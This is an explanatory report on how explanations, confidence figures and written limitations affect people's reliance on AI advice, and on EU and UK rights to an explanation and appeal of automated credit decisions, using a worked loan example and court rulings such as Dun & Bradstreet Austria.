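*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning that a system's reasons may not help people notice its mistakes, as many designers had hoped they would. In the study, 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients in 17 scenarios. Twelve scenarios included a recommendation from a simulated AI system, and a third of the recommendations were deliberately poor. Experts had rated each drug for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

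The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.298 with a poor recommendation, and 0.262 when the poor recommendation came with a simple explanation listing four facts from the patient's history. They were as confident with the poor recommendation and explanation as they were without any recommendation. The explanation clearly did not prevent the drop. Much of the drop came from the poor recommendation itself, and the experiment was too small to show how much the explanation added.

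*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people advised by an AI about as accurate as they were, so each could in principle correct the other. The 1,626 participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. Across the tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

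*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for such results. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and most earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in hard mazes, where following an explanation was much less work than solving the maze, but made no difference in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more.

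If that account is right, telling the loan officer that missed payments raised the score will achieve little, because the officer would still have to find and check them. A link to the two entries, with the lender's name and the dates, makes checking quick. However, anyone can verify the answer to a maze on the spot, while no explanation lets an officer verify today whether someone will repay over three years. An explanation can therefore expose wrong inputs more easily than a wrong estimate.

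Recent experiments with language models fit this pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What people saw | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
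|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations led people to agree more with every kind of answer, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Which display produces the most correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, sources alone do best. If it is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did here, an explanation with sources does best, at about 74% correct. But anyone who accepted every answer would score 90%, so a high score is poor evidence that people understood what they read.

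Sources help mainly if people open them, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. Kim and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people were right more often if its explanation contradicted itself (30.3%) than if it was consistent (16.7%). This suggests that a wrong output is more dangerous when its explanation is consistent, and language models are good at producing consistent explanations.

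The content of the explanation matters too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12% in a question-answering experiment. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. At a bank, the danger is that an officer makes the same decision as before but feels less need to phone the applicant.

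### Confidence and stated accuracy

Participants in that last experiment knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Following it on every question would have brought them close to 76%, but their accuracy stayed below 50%. The surer they were of their own answer beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a different one from the AI. An officer who already has a view of the applicant may likewise give little weight to an accuracy figure in the instructions for use.

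Showing users the AI's confidence in each case has mixed effects. The beer review result is encouraging, but the experiment did not separate the value of the confidence figure from that of the AI's answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, but the type of explanation did not affect how sure they were. Being surer helps only if the AI's certainty is justified. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers.

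*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) tested a more drastic remedy, adjusting calibrated probabilities before displaying them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choices under risk, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Compensating for this improved people's decisions. A bank should hesitate to copy the method, because if the software displays an estimate of 18% as 13%, the officer cannot give the applicant a truthful account of the score, and the displayed figure is no longer calibrated.

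### Practice with feedback

People can learn to correct for a system that overstates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence. The participants judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was their only useful clue.

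With an overconfident AI, participants correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They adapted just as well to an underconfident AI. Another AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, and 44% of the people who used it never learned to interpret its confidence correctly. People apparently learn to adjust for confidence that is too high or too low much more easily than for confidence that is reversed.

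Loan officers have far worse conditions for learning. They may wait three years to find out whether a loan is repaid, they never find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a single default does not show whether 18% was too high or too low. Training could make up for some of this. For example, the bank could give officers 50 old files with scores near 18%, ask them to predict each result, and then tell them that nine of the borrowers defaulted. The exercise would also make it hard for officers to keep treating 18% as a yes-or-no prediction.

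General knowledge of AI seems to be a poor substitute for this sort of practice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". Yet the more familiar clinicians chose slightly worse drugs, were more confident, and rated the recommendations as more helpful. None of the clinicians could learn when a system was reliable, because Jacobs and colleagues presented each recommendation as coming from a different model.

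Examples of mistakes can put people off a system without teaching them when it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the AI less, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. An officer who studies ten bad scores may come to distrust scores in general. The training should therefore show what the bad scores had in common, and include similar-looking files where the score was sound.

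### Reading about limitations in advance

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of something like instructions for use, in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They gave 418 people in Britain one of five introductions to the skin-cancer tool mentioned above. The shortest had no examples. Others added examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fullest also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Participants then rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how accurate they thought it was.

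Examples alone made no reliable difference. Compared with the shortest version, the introduction with the stated limitation changed how closely people's ratings matched the tool's real performance, but only on some measures and not consistently. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in that match, while the set of cases a person saw explained about a third. People did not improve over the 15 cases, probably because nobody told them which predictions were right.

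This is weak evidence that written limitations help, and the experiment measured trust rather than decisions. The participants were members of the public who were not responsible for any patients. A loan officer who sees the same sheet every week might remember more of it or might stop reading it.

General warnings do not look promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some settings, but the measures generally did not make people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

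Missing information can do harm. According to the EDPS, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, partly because of limited transparency and inadequate training. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. This does not show that a longer manual would have been enough to prevent the crashes.

### Warnings that an officer can act on

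Taken together, the experiments favour warnings that identify a specific condition, show what goes wrong and make the check easy. The bank's instruction sheet could replace vague cautions as follows, using the invented figures from the sample sheet where they apply:

| Vague caution | Condition and example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Results may vary between groups" | The applicant has under three years of local credit records. Of 90 such borrowers with scores of 16% to 20%, only 10 defaulted. | Refer the file to a senior officer |
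| "Data may contain errors" | The applicant disputes a missed payment. In one past case, a bank had entered a direct debit twice. | Check the entry with the lender, correct it and run the score again |
| "Always use human judgement" | The file shows missed payments. The system cannot know that someone was in hospital. | Ask the applicant before refusing |

The skin-cancer experiment supports the first column of improvements, a specific condition, but its evidence for examples is mixed. The support for stating an action is mainly an inference from the maze experiments, since an officer who knows exactly whom to call needs less effort to check. The software could also show each warning only on the files it concerns. If 10% of applicants have short credit records, an officer with 30 files a day would see the warning about short records roughly three times a day and might still notice it.

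### What a proper test would measure

Researchers often recommend written guidance without testing it. *Show Me How* (2025), a study of AI advice for non-experts, suggests manuals, tutorial videos or warnings in the app about known faults, and leaves their effect to future research. A bank could run such a test itself by randomly giving its officers different instructions and the same 100 practice files, 20 of which have wrong scores. The results might look like this:

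| Instructions (invented results) | Wrong scores corrected, out of 20 | Sound scores overridden, out of 80 | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| General caution | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Specific warnings with actions | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Counting only corrected scores would make the two sets of instructions look equally good, although the general caution made the officers' decisions worse overall. The bank should also ask officers what 18% means, record whether they took the stated action, and measure how long they needed. It should include some wrong scores with causes that the sheet does not mention, to see whether officers stop looking once they have worked through its list. Repeating the test two months later would show how much they had forgotten.

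### What published documentation contains

Most audits of AI documentation examine model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models there have no card and fewer than 15% have their accuracy documented. Existing cards often omit the information a reviewer most needs. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 cards by hand and found that 96% lacked details of bias, risks and limitations, and 99% did not describe uses to avoid.

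Other audits had better results, partly because they used different samples and standards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, but it searched for keywords and did not judge the content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how detailed 100 cards were. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and test measures. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in detail. The performance figures in cards may also differ from results in use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent deployments.

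These cards show what developers tend to leave out when nobody checks. They are a poor guide to what providers will write once the AI Act requires instructions, because the cards are voluntary and many describe free models that no bank would use to score applicants.

Nobody outside the organisation that publishes them verifies Britain's public-sector algorithm records. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), there were roughly eighty by 2025. One describes a tool that Hampshire and Thames Valley Police developed to grade the risk of domestic abuse. In the record, published in 2022, the police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold. The Government Digital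 Service's *working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools identified by March 2025. It also mentions a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and distinguished information that a form never requests from answers that officials leave blank. Few registers had questions about appeals, risks or outside evaluation. Those with longer forms often had many blanks, so adding questions to a form does not ensure that officials answer them.

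Much less is known about whether anyone uses these documents. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes a Dutch study in which regulators and campaign groups found the national register's information of limited use. Only 5% of the register's entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. But completing the entries made officials think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. Similarly, a provider that has to write down when its credit score fails may discover that it has never tested the score on people with short credit records.

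## What must a person be told about a decision in order to challenge it?

To challenge an automated decision, a person needs to know which of their data the organisation used and how those data led to the result. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to such an explanation, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. An explanation of a single decision can reveal wrong data or missing facts, but it rarely shows whether the system's estimate was sound. To judge that, people also need the test results and warnings that belong in the instructions for use.

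### What the law requires, and when

Several EU rules could give the loan applicant an explanation:

| Rule | When it applies | What the bank must explain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When the bank collects the applicant's data or gets them from someone else | That it makes automated decisions, how they work and what they may lead to | The bank cannot yet say why it will refuse this applicant |
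| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | When the applicant asks | How the system reached this result | It requires an automated decision under Article 22 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | When a credit assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | It covers only consumer credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | When a significant decision relies on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicants can hardly use it before December 2027 |

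The three GDPR articles all require, in the same words, "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for decisions that fall under Article 22. The words "at least" leave room for a wider duty, but Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Yourself*, knew of no case that had applied it beyond Article 22. They also stress that the organisation making the decision owes the explanation even if another company built the system, so the bank has to get the necessary information from its supplier.

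If a loan officer really assessed the file, Article 15(1)(h) doesn't help the applicant. The applicant can still ask for a copy of their personal data under the rest of Article 15 and learn that the bank recorded two missed payments and an 18% score, but they can't use the GDPR to find out how the payments led to the score.

The Consumer Credit Directive fills this gap for many loans, because automated processing only has to be "involved" for it to apply. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on the right to explanation, consumers can also give their side and ask the lender to review its assessment and its refusal.

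Article 86 also applies when a human takes the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes its standard of "clear and meaningful explanations". The article applies only if the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law already provides the same right. The system must also be high-risk, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank with an older system could argue that the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86.

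Courts have already asked what Article 86 means. EUR-Lex's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) records a Bulgarian court asking whether the article entitles phone customers to know how a company's software produced their bills. EU Law Radar reports another question, whether an expert's check of an AI result satisfies the article. If it did, a bank could tell the applicant only that a qualified officer had checked the 18%, which would give them nothing to challenge.

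### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything more.

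The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation inadequate. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

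That court appointed an expert to help it establish exactly what the agency had to give CK. The expert said that she should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert also said that the agency should give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. She had good reason to check it, because the agency's information suggested that her credit was very good, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract.

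The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Some translations of the GDPR ask for useful information and others for relevant or significant information, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. Its main argument was that the explanation is meant to help people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

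A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. An applicant who receives a list of all 300 weights still cannot tell what mattered in the decision. The organisation must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

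The court said less about how people can check whether an explanation is true. It did not adopt the expert's list, but said that CK could check her data through the general right of access, and that the agency would have to explain any difference between the good rating it had told her about and the bad one that led to the refusal. Someone who suspects an explanation is false will probably still need a regulator or a court to examine the system.

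The court ruled that trade secret claims must be decided case by case. An organisation that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception.

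### How later courts have applied the ruling

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (April 2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth turned the standard into a detailed order. A woman had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused each time. The court ordered the credit agency that had scored her to list the data behind each score and state what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items make no difference individually, the agency must state the effect of leaving them all out. For example, if a system checks only whether someone has missed any payments, leaving out one of two missed payments wouldn't change the score, so the list would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

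The court rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy because it did not think outsiders could rebuild the system from such answers. Because the banks had paid for the scores, the court also presumed that the scores had been decisive unless the agency could show otherwise. It awarded the woman €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness, although it thought the banks might well have refused her anyway. Most of her other claims failed, and she had to pay three quarters of the costs.

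Other German courts have disagreed about when credit agencies owe an explanation. LG München II (2025), also in April, denied information about the logic where there was no Article 22 decision, and accepted that the algorithm was a trade secret. OLG Bamberg, a higher regional court, took a similarly narrow view in a preliminary notice, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), which considered that calculating or passing on a score is not enough for Article 22 if someone else then makes the decision on their own responsibility. This fits the SCHUFA judgment only if the lender really decides for itself. By contrast, IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled against SCHUFA in December 2025. According to its report, the court found general information insufficient and required the regulator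 to make SCHUFA explain how it had produced the claimant's own profile.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court requires evidence of an actual decision before a person is owed an explanation. Its ruling of 11 June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) concerned a mail-order company that had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court had ordered an explanation because such scores could lead to automatic refusals. The higher court overturned that order because nobody had established that a decision about this man had followed, or how it had affected him.

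A loan applicant with a refusal letter can easily meet this requirement, but it is harder for an online shopper who never sees an option to pay by instalments. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that an Austrian court has asked the Court of Justice whether automatically withholding such options because of a credit rating is an automated decision.

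### The explanation the loan applicant should receive

Suppose, to keep the calculation short, that the bank's system uses only missed payments and years in the present job. It first calculates a number, z:

z = −1.1 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.4 × years in job

It then converts z into a risk of default, where e is about 2.718:

risk = 1/(1 + e^−z)

With two missed payments and five years in the job, z is −1.1 + 1.6 − 2.0 = −1.5, and the risk is 18%. With one missed payment, z is −2.3 and the risk is 9%, below the bank's 12% limit. If the software took the decision alone, the bank could write:

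> We have refused your application. Our software made this decision, and no member of staff assessed your case. The software estimated an 18% risk that you would fall at least 90 days behind on payments before the loan ended, and we refuse applications above 12%. It used two facts about you. Your credit record shows that you missed payments to another bank on 3 March and 3 April 2025, which raised the estimate. You told us that you have been in your present job for five years, and more years would have lowered it. With one missed payment, the estimate would have been 9%. With two missed payments and six years and three months in your job, it would have been just under 12%. We would have approved the loan in either case. The software had no information about why you missed the payments. You can tell us if an entry is wrong or if we should consider anything else, and you can ask for a member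 of staff to review the decision.

The letter gives the applicant good grounds for some challenges and no information about others:

| Possible challenge | Does the letter help? |
|---|---|
| One of the payments was never late | Yes. It identifies the entry and shows that correcting it would change the result. |
| The bank has the wrong starting date for the job | Yes. Seven years instead of five would also give 9%. |
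| The applicant was in hospital | Partly. It invites them to say so, but cannot show how much it would change the risk. |
| The system overestimates the risk for people like this applicant | No |
| The provider did not design the system for this kind of loan | No |
| The system discriminates against a group | No |

If an officer assessed the file, the letter should also say what the officer considered and why it did not change the result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that decisions involving a human assessor are harder to challenge, because the assessor may use a good estimate badly or make up for a bad one.

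### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

The letter combines two common kinds of explanation. A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision.

An attribution depends on what the bank compares the applicant with. If the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, this applicant's two add 1.2 to z (0.8 × 1.5). If the average applicant has been in their job for four years, this applicant's five years subtract 0.4. If the average is six years, the same five years add 0.4. The bank could therefore truthfully tell the applicant either that their time in the job had helped them or that it had hurt them.

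The Bayreuth court's order is similarly ambiguous. The estimate without one missed payment is clearly 9%, and without both it is 4%. But the estimate "without" the applicant's time in the job could be 62% if the system counts it as zero years, or 13% if it uses six. An agency that follows the order has to choose a number of years, and should tell the person which number it used.

There are usually many counterfactuals, so the bank also chooses which ones to give. Huang and Grote distinguish counterfactuals that help someone get a better decision in future from those that help them contest a past one. Staying in the job for another 15 months may help the applicant with a future decision, but it would not show that the refusal was wrong. If the letter mentioned only the job, an applicant whose payment was wrongly recorded might wait 15 months and never discover the mistake. Huang and Grote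 cite the term "explanation hacking" for choosing the explanation that best suits the decision-maker.

Giving people more counterfactuals reduces this risk but reveals more of the system. In this small example, anyone who knows the form of the equation can use the three estimates in the letter to work out all three of its numbers, at least roughly. Real credit scores usually have many more inputs, so the Bayreuth court was probably right that a few answers to one person would not let a competitor copy the system. A competitor that collected thousands of answers might be able to copy it.

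### Can these explanations show that a decision was wrong?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods cannot show whether a bank was wrong to refuse an applicant. The paper judges the decision by the bank's own standard, under which a refusal is wrong if the applicant's true risk, given accurate data, is within the bank's limit. The bank knows only its estimate of that risk.

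The argument about counterfactuals starts from the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. In the example, someone with two missed payments and 6.2 years in the job has an estimated risk of 12.1%, so the bank refuses the loan. Someone with 6.3 years has an estimated risk of 11.7% and gets the loan. If the two should get the same result, one decision is wrong, but that could be the approval. Any fixed limit will also separate some people who are almost identical.

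They make a similar argument about LIME, a method that approximates a complicated system with a simple formula for applicants close to the real one. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. If common sense is right that it should not, the system's estimates must be wrong for some similar applicants, but its estimate for this applicant may still be right. Even a wrong estimate may not change the decision. For example, the system might put this applicant's risk at 18% when it is really 15%, and the bank would refuse them at either figure. The third method, Anchors, finds conditions that almost always produce the same decision for similar people, such as "two missed payments, so refuse". A conflict with common sense again shows only that the system makes a wrong decision for some similar applicant.

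This reasoning is convincing about proof, but a person does not always need proof. Huang and Grote require only that the information show a possibility of error serious enough for the organisation to review the decision. Strange explanations can meet that standard. Evans and colleagues describe a hospital system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had died less often in the past. They had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the system's rules, but they were experts with access to the whole system. A patient would have seen only their own result.

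Discrimination is a further exception, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. An applicant who would have got an interview if they were white and otherwise identical has grounds to object, however accurate the system is. Finding such a counterfactual can take many attempts. Huang and Grote note that changing only race or only gender might make no difference, while changing both does. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. Proxies such as postcodes, which can stand in for race, make the search harder.

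Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify changing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. If one of the applicant's payments was wrongly recorded as late, the corrected risk is 9% and the bank should approve the loan under its own rule. Huang and Grote agree that a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find such errors, and that the bank should show people their data and ask whether the data are correct.

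The second kind is relevant evidence that the system did not consider, such as the hospital stay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence cannot increase the expected number of errors if the decision-maker uses it perfectly. Real reviewers use evidence imperfectly, as the bail judges described earlier did. The applicant should be able to submit the hospital letter, but the officer still has to estimate how much it changes the risk.

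The third is disagreement between equally good models. A provider can train many models on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as a random starting point. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This is not the chance that the refusal is wrong, because if refusing is correct, all 70 models that refuse are right, including the bank's. The disagreement is a good reason to review the case, but agreement among all 100 would not prove the refusal right, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

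Freiesleben and colleagues think that the GDPR already gives people arguable rights to all this evidence. The case is strong for data and additional facts, because the GDPR gives people access to the data and lets them express their point of view. It is weaker for comparisons with other models, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not require. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a limited number of alternative inputs themselves. The judgment partly supports this, since it allows for an explanation of how different data would have changed the result, but it does not establish that people may choose which alternatives to test.

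Huang and Grote make a similar proposal. They say the number of questions has to be limited, because unlimited answers could expose the model or other people's data. Many people would also not know what to ask. In one of their examples, a system predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. To object, he has to understand how diet, iron and fatigue are linked. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the system and can help people choose their questions, though they accept that this would be expensive.

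### What the instructions for use add

An applicant can learn how the system arrived at 18% from an individual explanation, and whether to believe that figure from the instructions for use. A second applicant might also have two missed payments and five years in the same job, but have moved to the country two years ago while working for an international company. Both applicants would receive the same letter, but the test results on the sample sheet suggest that 18% is too high for people with short local credit records. This gives the second applicant a specific reason to ask for a review, though it doesn't prove that they would repay.

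The instructions also set out excluded uses. The sample system is for loans of €1,000 to €20,000. If the bank used it for a €30,000 loan, the calculation and the counterfactuals would look normal, and only the statement of purpose would show that the loan was too large for the system. Likewise, if nobody asked an applicant about the missed payments, the applicant could point to the sheet's instruction to ask about them.

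The bank needs this information from the provider too, but Evans and colleagues found in 2025 that it was still unclear exactly what providers would have to supply for explanations under the AI Act. Huang and Grote suggest giving people model cards that also list the features with the most influence on average, which would help them decide what to ask about. For the second applicant, the bank could add to the letter: "This system is less reliable for people with less than three years of credit records in this country. You have two."

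## How does an appeal work, and how often does it change the outcome?

An appeal lets someone add or correct facts and have a person with authority reconsider a decision. If a bank refused a loan because a payment was wrongly recorded as missed, it should correct the entry, recalculate the risk and decide again, normally within a month. In the few areas with published figures, from under 1% to 12% of refusals or claims lead to a challenge, and 44% to 82% of challenges succeed at least in part. These figures do not measure how many wrong decisions go unchallenged.

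### The rights in Article 22(3) and Article 22C

When an organisation justifies an automated decision by a contract or by consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the affected person to at least human intervention, a chance to give their side and a way to contest the result. Other articles contain the right to information about the decision. In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put all four rights into Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which covers every solely automated significant decision that uses personal data.

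The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from March, explains what it expects for each right:

| Right | What the ICO's draft asks for | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An explanation of this decision, not a repeat of the privacy notice, and how to challenge it | The data used, the period they cover, the 18% and the risk factors |
| Making representations | An easy way to give a point of view and add information the organisation missed | "I was in hospital when I missed the payments" |
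| Human intervention | A trained reviewer with all the original data, who can change the result | An officer reopens the file |
| Contesting | A clear process for challenging the decision | "I paid on 3 April, so the refusal is wrong" |

Someone can make representations without claiming the decision was wrong, for example by asking the bank to make allowances for an illness. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong and should change. Human intervention ensures that a person considers either kind of request. The ICO expects most people to use all three at once, so the bank shouldn't make applicants choose the right legal term.

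The ICO also distinguishes human intervention from human involvement. Involvement happens before the decision and helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. Intervention happens afterwards, at the affected person's request, so a bank does not provide it by spot-checking its refusals.

Under both the GDPR and the ICO's draft, the organisation has one month to act on a request. It can take two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. British ministers can add to the safeguards by regulation, or declare that a particular measure does not satisfy the safeguards.

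British police have more freedom, because they can withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may never know there was anything to appeal.

### The loan appeal, step by step

Suppose the bank's software refused the loan automatically and the applicant received the letter from the previous section, which lists missed payments on 3 March and 3 April 2025. The applicant did miss the March payment, but their bank statement shows that the April one went out on time.

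| Step | What should happen | If instructions or records are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter says that software refused the loan and how to appeal | The applicant may not know that they have a right to a human review |
| Reasons | The letter names both payments and gives the estimate with only one | The applicant cannot tell which fact to check |
| Evidence | The applicant sends the bank statement | Without a record of where the entry came from, the bank doesn't know whom to ask |
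| Fresh reviewer | An officer with no part in the refusal takes the case | The bank cannot show who reviewed it, or whether they had the authority to change it |
| Instructions | The sheet warns officers to distrust the score if the applicant disputes an entry | The officer may assume that the score already allows for such errors |
| Logs | The log shows the inputs, the 18% and the software version | The officer cannot establish what caused the refusal |
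| Corrected data | The other lender confirms the payment, and the bank corrects the entry | The same error may return with the next update |
| New decision | The estimate falls to 9%, below the 12% limit, and the officer approves the loan | The bank has to assess the application again from the beginning |
| Written reasons | The bank explains what it checked and why the result changed | Neither the applicant nor an auditor can tell whether the bank really reviewed the case |

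Having someone new to the case review the appeal is good practice, though Article 22(3) does not expressly require it. When software made the decision, almost any officer is new to the case. A new reviewer matters more if the bank's staff confirmed the refusal, because someone who has already defended a result may be reluctant to abandon it.

The officer should first rerun the version of the software that produced the 18%, changing only the disputed payment. If the provider has since updated the software, a lower score from the newer version might come from the update, and the bank would not learn whether the wrong entry had caused the refusal. The bank can then run the current version as well.

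Even after the bank corrects its own file, the next lender may also refuse the applicant if the credit agency still lists two missed payments. The GDPR's right to rectification lets the applicant demand a correction from the agency and from the lender that reported the disputed entry. The applicant can also ask the bank to restrict its use of the entry while it checks the entry's accuracy.

The bank's final letter could be short:

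> We have approved your application. The other lender confirmed that it received your April 2025 payment on time. We corrected our record and ran the same version of our software again. The estimated risk fell from 18% to 9%, which is below our limit of 12%. We have told the credit agency about the error. One missed payment, from March 2025, remains on your record.

If both payments really were late, rerunning the software will produce 18% again, so the officer has to weigh the hospital stay personally and explain that judgement if the answer is still no. "We have reviewed your case and the decision stands" would leave the applicant no better informed.

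### Regulators, courts and compensation

An applicant in the EU who cannot resolve the dispute with the bank can complain to the data protection authority, sue the bank, or do both. The authority can order the bank to comply with the GDPR. If the authority does not deal with the complaint, or gives the applicant no update for three months, the applicant can take it to court. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in two other cases about SCHUFA that national courts must be able to fully review an authority's decision on a complaint.

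None of these routes gives the applicant a right to the loan. A court can find that the bank used wrong data or denied a proper review, but the bank may then reconsider the application and still refuse it for a lawful reason.

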